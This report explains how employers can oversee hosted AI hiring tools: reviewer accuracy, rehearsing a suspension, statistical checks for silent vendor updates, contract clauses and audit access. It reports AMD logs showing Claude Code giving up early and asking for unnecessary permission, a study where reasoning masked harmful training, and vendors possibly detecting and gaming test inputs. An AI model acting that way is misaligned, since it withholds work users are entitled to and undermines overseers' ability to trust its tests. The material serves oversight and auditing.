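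In May 2026 the Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert evidence supporting any request to represent other patients. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended that deadline to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining ones, so a trial is some way off.

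### How accurate reviewers have to be

Even reviewers who are free to disagree can do more harm than good. Suppose the employer's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Recruiters review them all, catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reverse 3% of the 950 correct recommendations. The number of errors left is

50 × (1 − 0.40) + 950 × 0.03 = 30 + 28.5 = 58.5

The recruiters corrected 20 errors but introduced about 28 new ones, so the employer ended up with about 58 errors instead of 50. If the employer had counted only the errors they caught, the review would have looked like a success. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends testing people on both catching errors and leaving correct output alone.

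To find the break-even point, let c be the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct recommendations they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

50c > 950f, or c > 19f

With f at 3%, the recruiters would have to catch more than 57% of the errors. More generally, if a share e of the tool's recommendations is wrong, reviewers need

c > f × (1 − e) / e

so they have a harder job when the tool is more accurate:

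| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of errors reviewers must catch, if they wrongly reverse 3% of correct ones |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 12% |
| 10% | More than 27% |
| 5% | More than 57% |
| 1% | Impossible, even if they catch every error |

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If the employer thinks each of the tool's errors is twice as harmful as a recruiter's, perhaps because they repeatedly affect the same group of people, the 50 original errors count as 100. After review, the total is 60 + 28.5, or 88.5, so review by the same recruiters now does more good than harm.

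The employer can also get better results by choosing which applicants its recruiters review. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants scored close to the cut-off, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. If recruiters review only those 200, with the same skill as before, they correct 12 errors and introduce about 5, which leaves about 43. The employer can do this without the vendor's help because it sees the scores. But nobody would review a good applicant whom the tool scored at 20.

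To learn its recruiters' actual rates, the employer can mix old or invented applications into their work, some with misleading scores. The right answer in each case should be reasonably clear, for instance because several experienced managers agreed on it. The employer also needs many cases with correct scores, because when 5% of recommendations are wrong, each percentage point of wrongful reversals raises the break-even by 19 points.

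### Rehearsing a suspension

An employer can stop the tool altogether without recruiters spotting individual errors, but only if it can work without the tool. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Abhishek Sharma describes readiness assessments he carried out for about a dozen organisations. They typically pointed to an organisational chart when he asked who oversaw an AI system, but often fell silent when he asked what would make them suspend it or whom staff should tell. Sharma is a consultant reporting on a small number of clients, so his account does not show how common the problem is, but any buyer can easily ask itself the same questions.

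A better test is to actually suspend the tool. In an ordinary week, the employer could tell recruiters on Monday that the scores are unavailable and see whether they can produce a shortlist by Friday. At 1,000 applications a year, this employer would receive about 20 that week. Reading each for ten minutes would take a little over three hours, so the recruiters should manage easily. An employer that received 1,000 applications a week would need about 167 hours, or more than four full-time recruiters.

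The person on duty, rather than the project's sponsor, should start the suspension, because a real fault may appear when the sponsor is on holiday. The employer should check that the scores have stopped affecting decisions, since the software might hide them but still use them to sort applicants. It should also find out whether recruiters can open the applications if the vendor's whole product is unavailable, which may depend on the contract's exit terms.

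Recruiters also need to practise reconsidering applicants the tool has already rejected. If the employer learns in June that an April update introduced a penalty for career breaks, switching the tool off helps only future applicants. Someone has to find everyone rejected since the update, work out which jobs are still open and reconsider those applications. The employer can't identify these applicants without a record of scores and dates.

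The shortlist from the rehearsal also needs checking, because recruiters working in a hurry may be less accurate than the tool or have prejudices of their own. The employer can run the tool on the same applications afterwards and have managers compare the two lists without knowing which is which. If the recruiters' list is much worse, the employer will be reluctant to stop the tool when it needs to. It can train more people or agree on a simpler fallback, such as interviewing everyone who meets a short list of requirements. Without that preparation, an employer that needs three weeks to find enough recruiters will probably keep using a faulty tool during that time.

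## Detecting changes the vendor makes after purchase

An employer that has rehearsed working without its ranking tool still has to notice when the tool goes wrong. Good results in tests before first use apply only to the version the employer tested. Approving a product once makes sense if it stays the same until its owner alters it, as an X-ray machine does, but a vendor can change a hosted AI system overnight for every customer at once. If the vendor doesn't tell the buyer, the change is a silent update.

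The vendor of a hosted system can:

- replace the model with a newer version
- edit a language model's hidden instructions
- add or tighten a filter that blocks some inputs or answers
- cut its costs, for instance by storing the model's weights less precisely (quantisation) or letting the model reason for less time
- retrain the system on new data, or let it keep learning from recruiters' decisions, as Dayforce's grading feature does.

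A version number reveals only some of these changes. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model's ID never change, but the systems that route requests, screen them for safety and select words from the model's probabilities can. In August 2025 a fault in one of these systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, while the model's ID stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests, and 16% in the worst hour. It also affected requests that businesses made to the model through Amazon's cloud service, but never more than 0.18% of them.

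### A monitoring routine

The employer should start keeping records as soon as it approves the tool. For each application, it should save the input, the score, the reason, the date and any version number the product shows. These records are personal data, so the employer also needs a rule for deleting them.

Live scores alone are a poor guide to whether the vendor has changed a hiring tool, because the applicants change too. If the rejection rate rises in June, the vendor may have changed the tool, or the employer may have advertised somewhere that attracted less suitable people. If the product accepts test applications, the employer can resubmit a fixed set of them, so that any change in their scores can't be due to different applicants.

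Most of the test set could come from past applicants whom the employer's managers would want to interview, since recruiters are unlikely to notice when the tool rejects such people. The employer should add some of the matched CVs it used to test for a career-break penalty. It should also check the dates on the CVs. One that lists a job as "2024 to present" gains a year of experience every year, so its score could rise without any change to the tool. If the product learns from recruiters' decisions, nobody should advance or reject the test applicants, because that would retrain the tool.

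The employer then submits the whole set regularly, perhaps monthly, and again whenever the vendor announces an update. With 1,000 applicants a year, a fault that appeared just after one monthly run would affect about 80 people before the next. A buyer that rents a hosted model may be able to test an update before it takes effect. Microsoft, for example, gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version of a hosted OpenAI model becomes the default, and customers can try the new version in the meantime. They should also check whether they have left automatic updates on.

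The tests have to use the same settings as the live product. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A buyer that tested with reasoning on but switched it off in daily use to save money could miss a change like this.

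Kaplan also found that the harmful training affected some kinds of behaviour much more than others, so a single overall score would have missed it. The employer should therefore compare the overall rejection rate, the spread of scores, and the results for applicants with career breaks. An update could raise some applicants' scores and lower others' without changing the number rejected.

The employer should also decide in advance what each result will lead to. Otherwise, managers in a hurry to fill jobs will be tempted to explain an alarm away. Its plan might look like this:

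| Result of a run | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| Difference from the first run is below the alarm threshold | Files the result |
| Difference is above the threshold | Repeats the run the next day |
| Repeat is also above the threshold | Asks the vendor what changed; recruiters read every application until it answers |
| Repeat confirms a new penalty for career breaks, or a rise of 5 points or more in good applicants rejected | Suspends the tool and reconsiders everyone it rejected since the last normal run |

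### Telling a change from chance

Some tools always give the same application the same score. The applicant with the career break scored 54 each time the employer resubmitted her CV, so if she scored 51 next month, something would have changed. Other systems can give different outputs for the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random from the most likely options, and the probabilities of those words can also shift slightly depending on what other requests the computer is handling.

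The employer therefore needs to know how much two runs differ when nothing has changed. It can find out by running the whole set twice on the first day, which Kaplan calls a null test. To judge a later run, it can use a permutation test. A program goes through the CVs, swapping each one's old and new scores with a 50% chance, and then recalculates the average difference between the runs. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what differences chance alone would produce. If only 10 of the 1,000 are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the tool had not changed.

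The test also needs enough CVs to notice a change that matters. Suppose the tool rejects 20% of the good applicants in the test set, and the employer wants to notice a rise to 25%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. If each run used different applications, the number needed per run would be

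n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

or roughly 1,100. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Smaller changes need far more applications, and noticing a rise from 20% to 22.5% would take about 4,200 per run. If this employer relied on live applications, it would need more than a year of them after the change to notice even the larger rise.

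Reusing the same CVs makes the test much cheaper, because differences between applicants cancel out and only the CVs whose result flips add noise. Suppose that out of every 100 CVs, 7 that used to pass now fail and 2 that used to fail now pass. The rejection rate still rises by 5 points, but the number needed falls to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 + 0.02) / 0.05² ≈ 280

The saving is smaller if the tool's answers vary a lot, because more CVs then change result at random. The employer also can't reach 280 CVs by making ten near-copies of each of 28, since the tool will probably treat the copies alike.

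A run without an alarm doesn't prove that nothing changed. If the employer used 200 different CVs in each run and the tool rejected 20% both times, the 95% confidence interval for the change would stretch from about −8 to +8 points. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An employer that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year. Testing at the 1% level would reduce that to about one every two years, but would raise the number of applications needed per run from 1,100 to about 1,600.

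### What researchers have found by checking hosted models

Researchers have used similar statistics to check commercial endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends its requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals and compare the answers. Eleven endpoints gave measurably different ones. All of Perplexity's failed, while those of several companies, including Microsoft and Together AI, passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

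Each test used 20 to 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each, and cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the original model as much as a different model would. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed using cost-saving methods that could alter the answers. But a difference does not by itself show that the answers were worse. The comparison also works only for models with public weights, so a buyer of a proprietary model can usually compare an endpoint's answers only with its earlier ones.

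*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) contains the best-known figures on change over time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March 2023 to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem step by step, even when told to, and called almost every number composite. Half the test numbers were composite, so it was right about half the time. These models are now outdated, and the change was not a silent update, since OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately. But a customer who switched versions without testing could have missed the drop in accuracy.

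Later, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes to models whose names stayed the same. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave for the first word of the answer. They counted a shift only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. Even with this high threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, nearly one per endpoint per year of monitoring. All but three affected models with public weights, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

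The researchers asked four of the companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so nobody outside the companies knows what most of the changes were. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, provided.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a method that uses only the text of a model's answers. The researchers looked for inputs for which two first words are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model then makes it give the same word every time. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different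 one, so a customer who read the notices would have known. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

An employer with a packaged tool can use this idea by including some CVs that score right at the cut-off. When the vendor updates the tool, the results for these CVs will flip first, though sometimes the update is harmless.

Neither study measured how much the changes mattered to users, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) suggests they can matter a great deal. It compared its October tests of GPT-5 with results another benchmark had published soon after the model's August launch, and found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. Differences in how the two sets of tests were run could explain part of the change in GPT-5's results.

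Resellers have a stronger motive to substitute a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The employer's vendor could receive a substituted model without knowing it.

A dishonest vendor could also recognise test inputs and send only those to the advertised model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Cryptographic proof of which model is running would be stronger evidence than any such test, but it needs the vendor's cooperation.

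Faults that affect few requests are hard to find even when the seller is honest. If Anthropic's routing error had affected 0.8% of the employer's 1,100 test applications, that would have been about nine, too few to change the rejection rate noticeably. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. It also allows for the undocumented settings that honest companies use, which tend to shift all the answers a little.

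### A decline that AMD found in its logs

In 2026 Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, used her company's logs to show that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she analysed more than 6,800 sessions. Cases in which the tool gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission had risen from none in early March to about ten a day. She linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic replied that the update changed only what users saw.

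Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced users' complaints to three other changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained this in the product. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic did not know about the bug, so it could not have warned customers. On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of testing had shown no harm. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

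Laurenzo's logs could show a decline but not its cause, and most buyers should expect the same of their own monitoring. The logs also could not rule out that AMD's engineers had started giving the tool harder work. Repeating a fixed set of tasks would have ruled that out. But a company that ran those tasks directly on the models through Anthropic's programming interface would have found nothing wrong, because all three changes were in the software around the models.

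### Agreeing on changes in advance

A buyer who monitors a system learns of a change only after the vendor has made it. Since December 2022, US law has let makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again to change a device significantly, but it can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

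The FDA's guidance asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for new makes of scanner, provided the new version catches at least 90% of the strokes in a set of test scans. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply to the FDA again.

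Hospitals still need their own tests, because a plan covers deliberate changes but not bugs, and the manufacturer's test patients may differ from the hospital's. For example, a retrained sepsis model could pass the manufacturer's test but still need a new cut-off at Michigan.

Hiring tools don't need approval from a body like the FDA, so their vendors have no application to attach a plan to. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. If the vendor sets out future changes in its initial conformity assessment, they don't count as substantial modifications. But vendors of hiring tools generally carry out that assessment themselves, so no outsider has to agree that the limits on those changes are sensible.

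An employer and its vendor could still agree on limits of their own. The vendor might be allowed to retrain the ranking tool as long as the share of good applicants it rejects rises by no more than two percentage points on an agreed test set, and the penalty for a career break does not grow. A vendor with thousands of customers won't run a different test for each of them, so buyers in the same industry would probably have to share one. They would also have to keep some test cases secret, or the vendor could tune its product to pass.

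This would be harder for general-purpose language models, because nobody can list every use a new version might affect. Their vendors could instead keep the old version running while each buyer tests the new one. An employer could rerun its 280 CVs in a day, but a hospital that has to wait for patients' outcomes might need months.

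## Writing access into the contract, or choosing not to buy

Few laws require a vendor to give customers a test account, or to keep an old version running while they test a new one, so a buyer that wants these things usually has to get them in the contract.

A contract right helps only if the buyer can do something when the vendor breaks it. Suing over a missed notice is rarely practical, because the employer would have to prove what the unannounced update cost it, and most of the harm fell on applicants it never met. It is better to agree on remedies that need no court, such as suspending the tool without paying for it or leaving early with a refund. Nine kinds of clause can replace some of the control that a buyer lacks:

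| Clause | Duty it serves | How the buyer enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | Audit; telling applicants about the tool | Withholds payment until the documents arrive | They are vague or describe an older version |
| **Test access** | Audit; finding counterfactuals | Treats lost access as a breach | The test account runs a different version from the live product |
| **Logs** | Audit; reconsidering rejected applicants | Exports them every month | They leave out the version number |
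| **Notice of changes** | Monitoring | Compares the notices with its own test runs | The vendor doesn't know about a change or thinks it too small to mention |
| **Frozen version** | Monitoring; undoing a bad update | Refuses to move until the new version passes its tests | The vendor's own supplier retires the model |
| **Help with explanations** | Explanation | Sends in real cases, with a deadline for answers | The answer repeats the one-line reason |
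| **Audit rights** | Audit | Sends an auditor, and sets a deadline for fixing faults | The buyer cannot afford the auditor |
| **Incident reports** | Override | Suspends the tool without paying | The deadline starts only once the vendor has identified the fault |
| **Exit** | Override | Holds back the last payment until it has its records | No other product can read the files |

### Documents, tests and logs

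The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a detailed, voluntary template for public bodies. It is a working document, not the Commission's official position. The clauses require the vendor to provide documentation that lets the buyer or an outsider assess whether the system meets the contract's requirements. This documentation covers the main design choices, the origin of the training data and the system's accuracy for particular groups. If the buyer asks, the vendor must also test the system in the buyer's environment. The buyer can demand the vendor's data sets too, unless the parties exclude them in an annex, as most vendors would presumably want.

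The template is weaker on logs. Under it, the vendor keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends, but live access is optional. An employer that discovers in June that an April update was faulty needs the April records immediately, so it should opt for live access.

US federal agencies follow M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It requires contracts to let an agency evaluate a system regularly, and vendors to provide the access and time this takes. The agency must choose the test data, which should resemble its real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but the results must then, if practicable, be detailed enough for someone else to check.

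Keeping test data from the vendor is difficult with a hosted product, because the buyer has to send every test case to the vendor's computers. So the contract also needs a promise that the vendor will not keep the cases or train on them.

Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) has had its own clause for contracts in which a large language model is a material feature. The clause would not cover a tool that scored applicants with an ordinary statistical formula. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that the government may run its own automated tests on the system in the form its staff use, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means to do so. Zava advises private buyers to try such tests during a pilot, because tests on a separate connection to the model may not reflect the finished product. For example, the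 three changes that made Claude Code worse were all in the software around the model.

### Changes and old versions

GSA's clause gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that makes the system less accurate or more biased, or that weakens its safeguards. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may already have used the altered system for weeks.

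The rules for replacing a model are more useful. Before retiring or replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency run the old model and its successor side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 for a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. Thirty days would be plenty of time for the employer to rerun its 280 test CVs, but only about 80 real applications would arrive in that period.

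If another company controls the model, the contractor has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A contractor that took all five business days would have left its customer with 54 of the 61 days' notice. OpenAI had scheduled its tool for testing models to shut down on 30 November too, so buyers should keep their test cases somewhere they control.

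M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. It also directs them to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features. But the memorandum does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI. The building-maintenance software whose vendor added a chatbot may well be such a product, so the rule on new features could fail to cover a case it seems intended for.

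The European Commission's contract template doesn't require the vendor to freeze the system's version or give advance notice of changes. The vendor must update the documentation and repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", but as in the AI Act, that term excludes changes the vendor planned from the start.

Canada's rules come closer to requiring a frozen version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets conditions for federal departments that use proprietary software in automated decisions. According to the law firm Osler, the vendor must deliver a copy of the software, let the department access and test the system, and allow it to authorise an outside audit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes partly automated decisions and appointments to the public service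 in the directive's scope, so a department that used the employer's ranking tool to hire would have to meet these conditions.

A department that keeps a copy of every release could in principle rerun a disputed decision on the version that made it. This works well for software that runs on the department's own machines, but a copy of a hosted product may be useless without the vendor's computers and any model the vendor rents from another company. Freezing a version also preserves its faults, so a contract should still let the vendor make urgent security repairs.

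### Explanations, audits and incidents

Under an optional part of the European template, the vendor must supply everything the buyer needs, including source code and data sets, to explain how the system produced a particular output and to let the person affected verify it. Such a clause would have given the Houston school district the information its teachers needed to verify their scores, but it is also the clause a vendor is most likely to strike out.

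GSA asks for less. Its contractors must provide, for systems that carry out tasks on their own, a summary of the steps taken, the sources consulted and who reviewed the work, as far as the system records these things. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A buyer can use it to learn what the system did, and often to find where an error came in, but not to learn why the model ranked one applicant above another.

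The European template lets the buyer audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial modification. The vendor must answer questions, make staff available for interview and open its premises. If the vendor does not fix a defect by the buyer's deadline, it is in default, and the buyer may publish the audit's conclusions. The buyer pays its auditor and covers the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach. These rights are extensive, but a small employer would struggle to pay for an audit. Some banks are required by law to obtain audit rights.

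The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports a 72-hour deadline for telling the agency about a material violation of the clause. An employer could ask the vendor to tell it within 72 hours when another customer finds discrimination in the tool, so that one buyer's testing would help protect the others.

### Leaving

M-25-22 requires terms that keep the cost of switching vendors from becoming prohibitive, such as the right to take data and models elsewhere. GSA's clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data when the contract closes, including backups and any model weights adjusted with that data, and to document the deletion. A buyer should export its records before then. Otherwise, if an applicant sues the employer a year later, the vendor may already have deleted the evidence, as the contract required.

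If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor can owe the cost of shutting the system down. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA capped the amount owed at 25% of the affected order's value. On a $200,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $50,000.

### What buyers manage to get

The US government is about as strong a buyer as there is, yet vendors still got it to narrow its proposed AI contract terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's March 2026 draft would have given the government a licence to use contractors' AI "for any lawful Government purpose". After industry objected, the June draft limited the licence to the work in the contract and added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. *Revised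 GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August.

GSA's June proposal would have let it suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with the model's performance problems. The final clause is broader and lets GSA suspend use at any time. Vendors may concede this right more readily than a right to inspect the product, because it doesn't affect them unless the buyer uses it.

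Wiley also notes that GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. A private buyer should ask for the same clause, because otherwise a recruiter who clicks "I agree" when logging in may accept terms that undo what the employer negotiated.

A vendor can also have little leverage over its own suppliers. The law firm Baker Botts, discussing the March draft, describes a 200-person company that sells document-analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though it used that AI under click-through terms it could not negotiate. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called similar obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable. GSA's final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which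 excludes a developer that only publishes its weights.

Many purchases are never negotiated. Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 18 employees of seven cities and found that cities often acquired AI outside the conventional purchasing process. A template contract clause doesn't help when a free trial gets no legal review. The sample is small, but *Fairness Theatre* describes public institutions acquiring AI in the same ways.

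Older evidence suggests that public buyers have long failed to obtain the records they need. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 US states about six prediction programs, and almost never received enough information to judge how a program worked. Governments often had few records to release, a problem that a documentation clause can prevent. Trade secrecy was also an obstacle, but they did not find it the biggest.

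Template clauses help buyers who know how to use them. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the European Commission's 2025 update to the model clauses as minor and says the accompanying commentary gives little help with putting them into practice. The Oregon State Bar warns that even the Commission's light version may be excessive for low-risk uses, such as drafting marketing text that a person will check.

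### Buying together

An employer's bargaining power depends mainly on how much the vendor would lose if the employer walked away. If keeping old versions available for testing would cost the vendor $200,000 a year and each customer pays $20,000, no single customer could persuade the vendor to keep them, even by offering to pay double. But fifty customers together pay $1 million, and the vendor could cover the cost by charging each of them $4,000 more.

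The fifty customers might still not ask the vendor to keep old versions. Once it keeps them for one customer, it can offer them to everyone at little extra cost, so each customer has a reason to wait for another to pay. Joint purchasing removes that reason because all the members commit at once. They can also share a lawyer, an auditor and a secret set of test cases.

GSA's clause is a form of joint purchasing. Alston & Bird notes that GSA designed it for government-wide contracts, through which many agencies buy. A small agency therefore gets terms it could not have won by itself.

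Joint purchasing has its own drawbacks. Members have to agree on one set of terms, which may suit none of them exactly, and private competitors that buy together must comply with competition law. It may also steer many employers to the same product, so that an applicant whom the tool misjudges is rejected by all of them. Each member would still have to test the tool on its own applicants, because a tool can perform differently at different organizations, as one sepsis model did at the four health systems.

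### Five clauses for the employer

An employer buying alone should ask for a few things that are cheap to supply and easy to check. In plain words, these are the five it needs most:

1. **Testing.** "You will give us a test account that runs the same version and settings as the tool that scores our applicants. We may submit up to 1,000 real, altered or invented applications a month. You will not train on them or treat them differently from live ones."
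2. **Changes.** "You will tell us at least 30 days before any change that could affect scores, and let us use the old and new versions side by side until then. If you have to make an urgent security repair, you will tell us within two working days."
3. **Records.** "Every month you will send us, in a common file format, each applicant's score, reason, date and version number, with the information the tool used."
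4. **Reasons.** "Within ten working days of our request, you will tell us which factors lowered an applicant's score the most. You will take them from the calculation itself, and we may pass them on to the applicant."
5. **Faults and leaving.** "You will tell us within 72 hours if you learn that the tool may treat a group of applicants unfairly. We may stop using the tool whenever we have reason to suspect this, and will not pay for that time. If you do not correct the fault within 60 days, or if you break any of these promises, we may leave with a refund for the unused period. You will delete our data only after we confirm that we have our records."

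The test account matters most because it lets the employer check whether the vendor is keeping its promises about system changes and reasons for rejections. The ten-day limit leaves time to meet Colorado's 30-day deadline for explaining a rejection. These terms leave out an audit right because this employer probably could not afford to use one. They leave out documentation because Colorado and the EU will both require vendors to supply some of it.

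The vendor is most likely to resist the second clause, especially if it rents its model from another company. The employer could then accept shorter notice in exchange for the right to suspend use and payment until it has tested the new version. If the vendor also refuses a test account, the employer should seriously consider doing without the tool.

### Running a model, narrowing the use or not buying

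The employer could download an open-weight model and write its own instructions for scoring CVs. It would then control the versions, logs and tests. If the model marked down candidates for career breaks, the employer could try to correct this by rewriting the instructions or training the model further, then test whether that worked.

An employer that ran an open-weight model itself still would not know what data the model was trained on. GSA's clause, as Wiley describes it, defines an open-weight model as one whose training code and data are not public. Only a "fully open" model comes with both. The employer would also need someone who can run the system, and in the EU it would probably become the provider. If the system discriminated, the employer would have no vendor to share the blame.

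Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company takes less skill, but Gao and her co-authors found that the host's version may not match the original. Because the weights are public, the employer could at least pay someone to repeat their comparison of the two.

An employer that keeps the vendor's tool can rely on it less when choosing whom to shortlist. Recruiters could read all 1,000 applications and use the scores only afterwards, to find high scorers they had passed over. The tool could then add people to the shortlist but never remove anyone, so its penalty for career breaks would do much less harm. But the employer would save no reading time. If recruiters read all the applications in order of score, they might finish sooner, but would probably give the people at the bottom less attention.

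An employer can lose less than it expects by not buying a tool. This one spares recruiters from reading the 728 applications below the cut-off, which saves about 121 hours a year at ten minutes each. Reviewing every rejection for five minutes would take 61 hours. Interviewing 36 randomly chosen low scorers, to see which good candidates the tool misses, would take another 36 if each interview lasts an hour. That would leave about 24 hours a year for monthly tests, record-keeping and letters to the vendor, so an employer of this size that checked its tool properly would save almost no time.

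A larger employer would reach a different answer. With 50,000 applications and the same rejection rate, the tool would save about 6,000 hours. Monthly test runs and 36 random interviews would take no longer than they do at the small firm, but reviewing every rejection would still use up half the hours saved.

Without the tool, the employer can again explain and correct its own method. A manager can ask a recruiter why she rejected someone and tell her to stop counting career breaks against people. But recruiters have prejudices too, and they are harder to test than software, because a recruiter shown the same 280 CVs every month would probably remember them. A short written scoring rule, such as points for a required licence and for supervisory experience, is easier to check. It may still disadvantage people with career breaks if it rewards unbroken service, but the employer could see that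 in the rule and change it.

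## Independent audits and the access they need

An employer that can't afford to send its own auditor to a vendor may be able to rely on an independent audit, which is an examination against stated criteria by a party that is neither the vendor nor the buyer. One audit can serve every customer of a product, and the auditor may get access that the vendor would never give each customer. How useful the audit is to a particular employer depends on how much the auditor could see and who decided what to look for.

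### The case against testing from outside

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much. A system can receive too many different inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which to try and are likely to miss a fault with an unusual trigger. If the ranking tool marked down everyone from one particular college, an auditor who submitted no CVs from that college would not discover it.

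White-box access makes the search more efficient. With a neural network, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the score. One calculation covers a whole CV, while an auditor without this access has to change one detail at a time and resubmit the CV. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

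An auditor with only black-box access can't test the parts of a product separately. If a tool combines a résumé parser, a scoring model and a filter, black-box tests may show that it penalises career breaks but not which part is responsible. A vendor that knows the test cases could then correct its results on those cases and leave the fault in place. Outside-the-box information, such as details of the training data, helps auditors choose better tests. An auditor who learned that the vendor had trained its model mostly on people with unbroken careers would know to look for a career-break penalty.

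Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and his co-authors call this claim unsubstantiated. They describe what auditors can do with each kind of access, but do not measure how much greater access would improve a given audit.

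### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did try to measure it. They varied access together with two other resources that auditors need: data, meaning the number of queries, and computing power. In place of a human auditor they used a small neural network called a probe. The probe receives whatever an auditor with a certain level of access would see, and learns from examples to give the audit's answer. A larger probe stands for an auditor with more computing power. The researchers ran every combination of the three resources 64 times on each of three tasks:

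| Task | Systems audited | What the probe has to work out | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness gap** | 1,650 small classifiers | How far apart the average predictions for two groups are | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing power |
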